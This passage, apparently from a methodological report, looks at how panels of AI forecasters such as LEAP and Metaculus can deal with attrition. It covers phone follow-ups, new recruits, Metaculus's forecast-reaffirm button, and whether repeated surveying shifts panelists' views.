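There seems to be no published experiment on what brings AI forecasters back. The closest good evidence comes from ELIPSS, a French research panel whose members answer a survey of about 20 minutes every month, a similar schedule to LEAP's. *Give them a call!* (Palat, Elie and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment that randomly divided 1,919 members into two groups. Both groups got email reminders, but in one group staff also phoned people who had missed the previous survey or the previous two. The table gives response rates over six surveys.

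| Member's recent record | Email only | Email and phone |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the previous survey | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Missed the previous survey | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| Missed the previous two | 28.1% | 44.1% |

The calls raised response by 16 to 18 percentage points among people who had started missing surveys, and cost about €6 per extra answer. The true effect on people who had missed two surveys may be larger than the table shows, because many in the phone group had already ignored a call after missing the first survey and were probably harder to persuade than those in the email group.

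Even with calls, more than a third of those who had missed one survey still did not respond, nor did more than half of those who had missed two. Palat and colleagues stopped phoning anyone who had missed more than two in a row. They suggest approaching such people again after a longer delay, but did not test this. Their results are therefore more useful for a panel like LEAP, which can follow up within weeks, than for Metaculus, where a forecaster who left may have been inactive since 2021.

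The experiment doesn't test the effect of payment, since the panel's vouchers didn't depend on which group a member was in. LEAP doesn't test it either, because it pays everyone in a group at the same rate.

Money and phone calls are useless if the organiser has lost contact with the person. Wagner and colleagues report that about 90% of the contact updates in the US Health and Retirement Study came from conversations between interviewers and participants, and few came from returned or forwarded post. LEAP's surveys are online, so the institute would have to ask for updates on the form. They also describe research in which answers to a question about plans to move house strongly predicted who would be hard to find later. The organiser of an AI panel could ask members whether they expect to change employer in the next year, and get a personal email address from those who say yes.

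### New recruits

A refreshment sample of new recruits doesn't require forecasters who left to return, but it gives the right answer only if the recruits are typical of the people the panel originally invited.

That condition is hard to meet in practice. ELIPSS recruited 27% of the people it sampled in 2012 and 32% in 2016, but only 14% in 2020. LEAP's rates are lower still, and they vary by profession:

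| Profession when recruited | People on LEAP's full list | Completed at least one survey | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

At these rates, the institute would need to invite about 575 people from industry to replace 20 industry experts. Most people left on the list have presumably already turned down or ignored an invitation, so a second round would probably have a lower acceptance rate. Referrals are easier, and LEAP's first members suggested 172 people. But panelists may recommend colleagues who think as they do, so if optimists have stayed and sceptics have left, referrals could make the imbalance worse.

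The institute would also have to decide whether to draw the recruits from the 2025 list or from a new one. The 2025 list is right for measuring how the experts of 2025 have changed their minds. Measuring what experts think today requires a new list, because the old one omits people such as someone who finished a doctorate in 2026 and now works on a leading AI model. A panel that runs for decades will need recruits from both lists and should keep their results separate.

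### Reaffirming a forecast

Metaculus has a much easier way to re-elicit forecasts. Users can list the questions they have forecast, oldest forecasts first, and see their last answer and its date. One click on "Reaffirm" enters the same forecast again with today's date. If someone who forecast 2045 in 2021 reaffirms it in 2026, the record shows that they still hold that view, which the 2021 forecast alone could not show.

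When forecasters don't reaffirm a forecast, it is still unclear whether they stand by it, because many who do will never press the reaffirm button. When Metaculus introduced the button, it said that reaffirming had no effect on a user's own score and recommended it as a way to improve the aggregate. Now that forecasts expire, reaffirming also keeps a forecast counting towards the user's score, but on the general AI question this makes a difference only after about 18 years.

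Reaffirming a forecast can have a large effect on the aggregate. If the forecaster with the 25th oldest of 100 forecasts reaffirms, their weight rises about 150-fold, from less than 0.04% of the total to more than 5%. This improves the aggregate if those who reaffirm are typical of everyone who still holds a view. If optimists reaffirm more often than sceptics, the button strengthens the composition effect. Metaculus doesn't seem to have published figures on who uses the button.

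Metaculus could learn more by emailing a random sample of people with old forecasts and asking them to choose between "I still think this", "I've changed my mind" and "I no longer follow this question". The last option would identify people who have abandoned a forecast but never thought to withdraw it. The result would depend on how many people replied.

### Does repeated asking change the answers?

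People who forecast inflation every month may start to pay more attention to prices or the news. The economists Gwangmin Kim and Carola Binder found evidence of this in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, in which the same US households answer questions every month for up to a year. After their first survey, people tended to forecast lower inflation and to be less uncertain about their forecasts. In a matched panel, this learning would look like a change in public opinion, even though households outside the survey hadn't learned the same things.

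LEAP's panelists have had many chances to learn. A panelist who completed the first seven waves had answered roughly 40 questions about AI, most of them with background information, by the time LEAP repeated the question on AI's impact. The institute had published the panel's Wave 1 forecasts in November 2025, so panelists could also compare their answers with everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background information may make forecasts less independent.

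Superforecasters began 0.36 levels below experts and ended 0.17 below them, so the gap roughly halved. They may have moved towards the experts' published average, or they may have responded more strongly than the experts did to the same news about AI.

The public's answers, however, are weak evidence that taking part did not push people towards expecting more from AI. Members of the public probably had the most to learn from the surveys, and they saw the same sort of material as everyone else. If taking part had this effect, their average should have moved at least as far as the experts', but it rose by only 0.07. The evidence is weak because they spent less time on each survey and may have paid less attention. Still, the inflation result is probably a poor guide to the size of any effect on AI experts, who were thinking about AI long before LEAP contacted them.

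Panelists who learn from taking a survey may be an advantage if the organiser wants the most accurate forecast, because they have thought harder about the subject. This learning is a problem when the panel is supposed to represent experts who have never taken part, or when readers treat the trend as a response to news alone.

New recruits alone can't settle the matter. If they give lower forecasts than long-standing members, the surveys may have changed the members' views, sceptics may have left, or the recruits may be an unusual group. Survey fatigue doesn't affect language models, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* collects forecasts of catastrophic risk from several of them every week. Such a series could help show how much the news alone should have moved people's forecasts. But it has its own composition effect whenever a new model replaces an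 old one, and it doesn't show what the people who left LEAP now think.

The institute could measure the effect of repeating a question by putting a new question to a random half of the panel this year and to everyone next year. Both halves would have seen the same news and completed the same other surveys, so a difference between their answers next year would come from having answered the question before, apart from chance and any difference in who dropped out. With 100 people in each half and answers that typically vary by 20 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points. Pooling several questions would make smaller effects detectable. Each panelist would also have fewer questions to answer in the first year.
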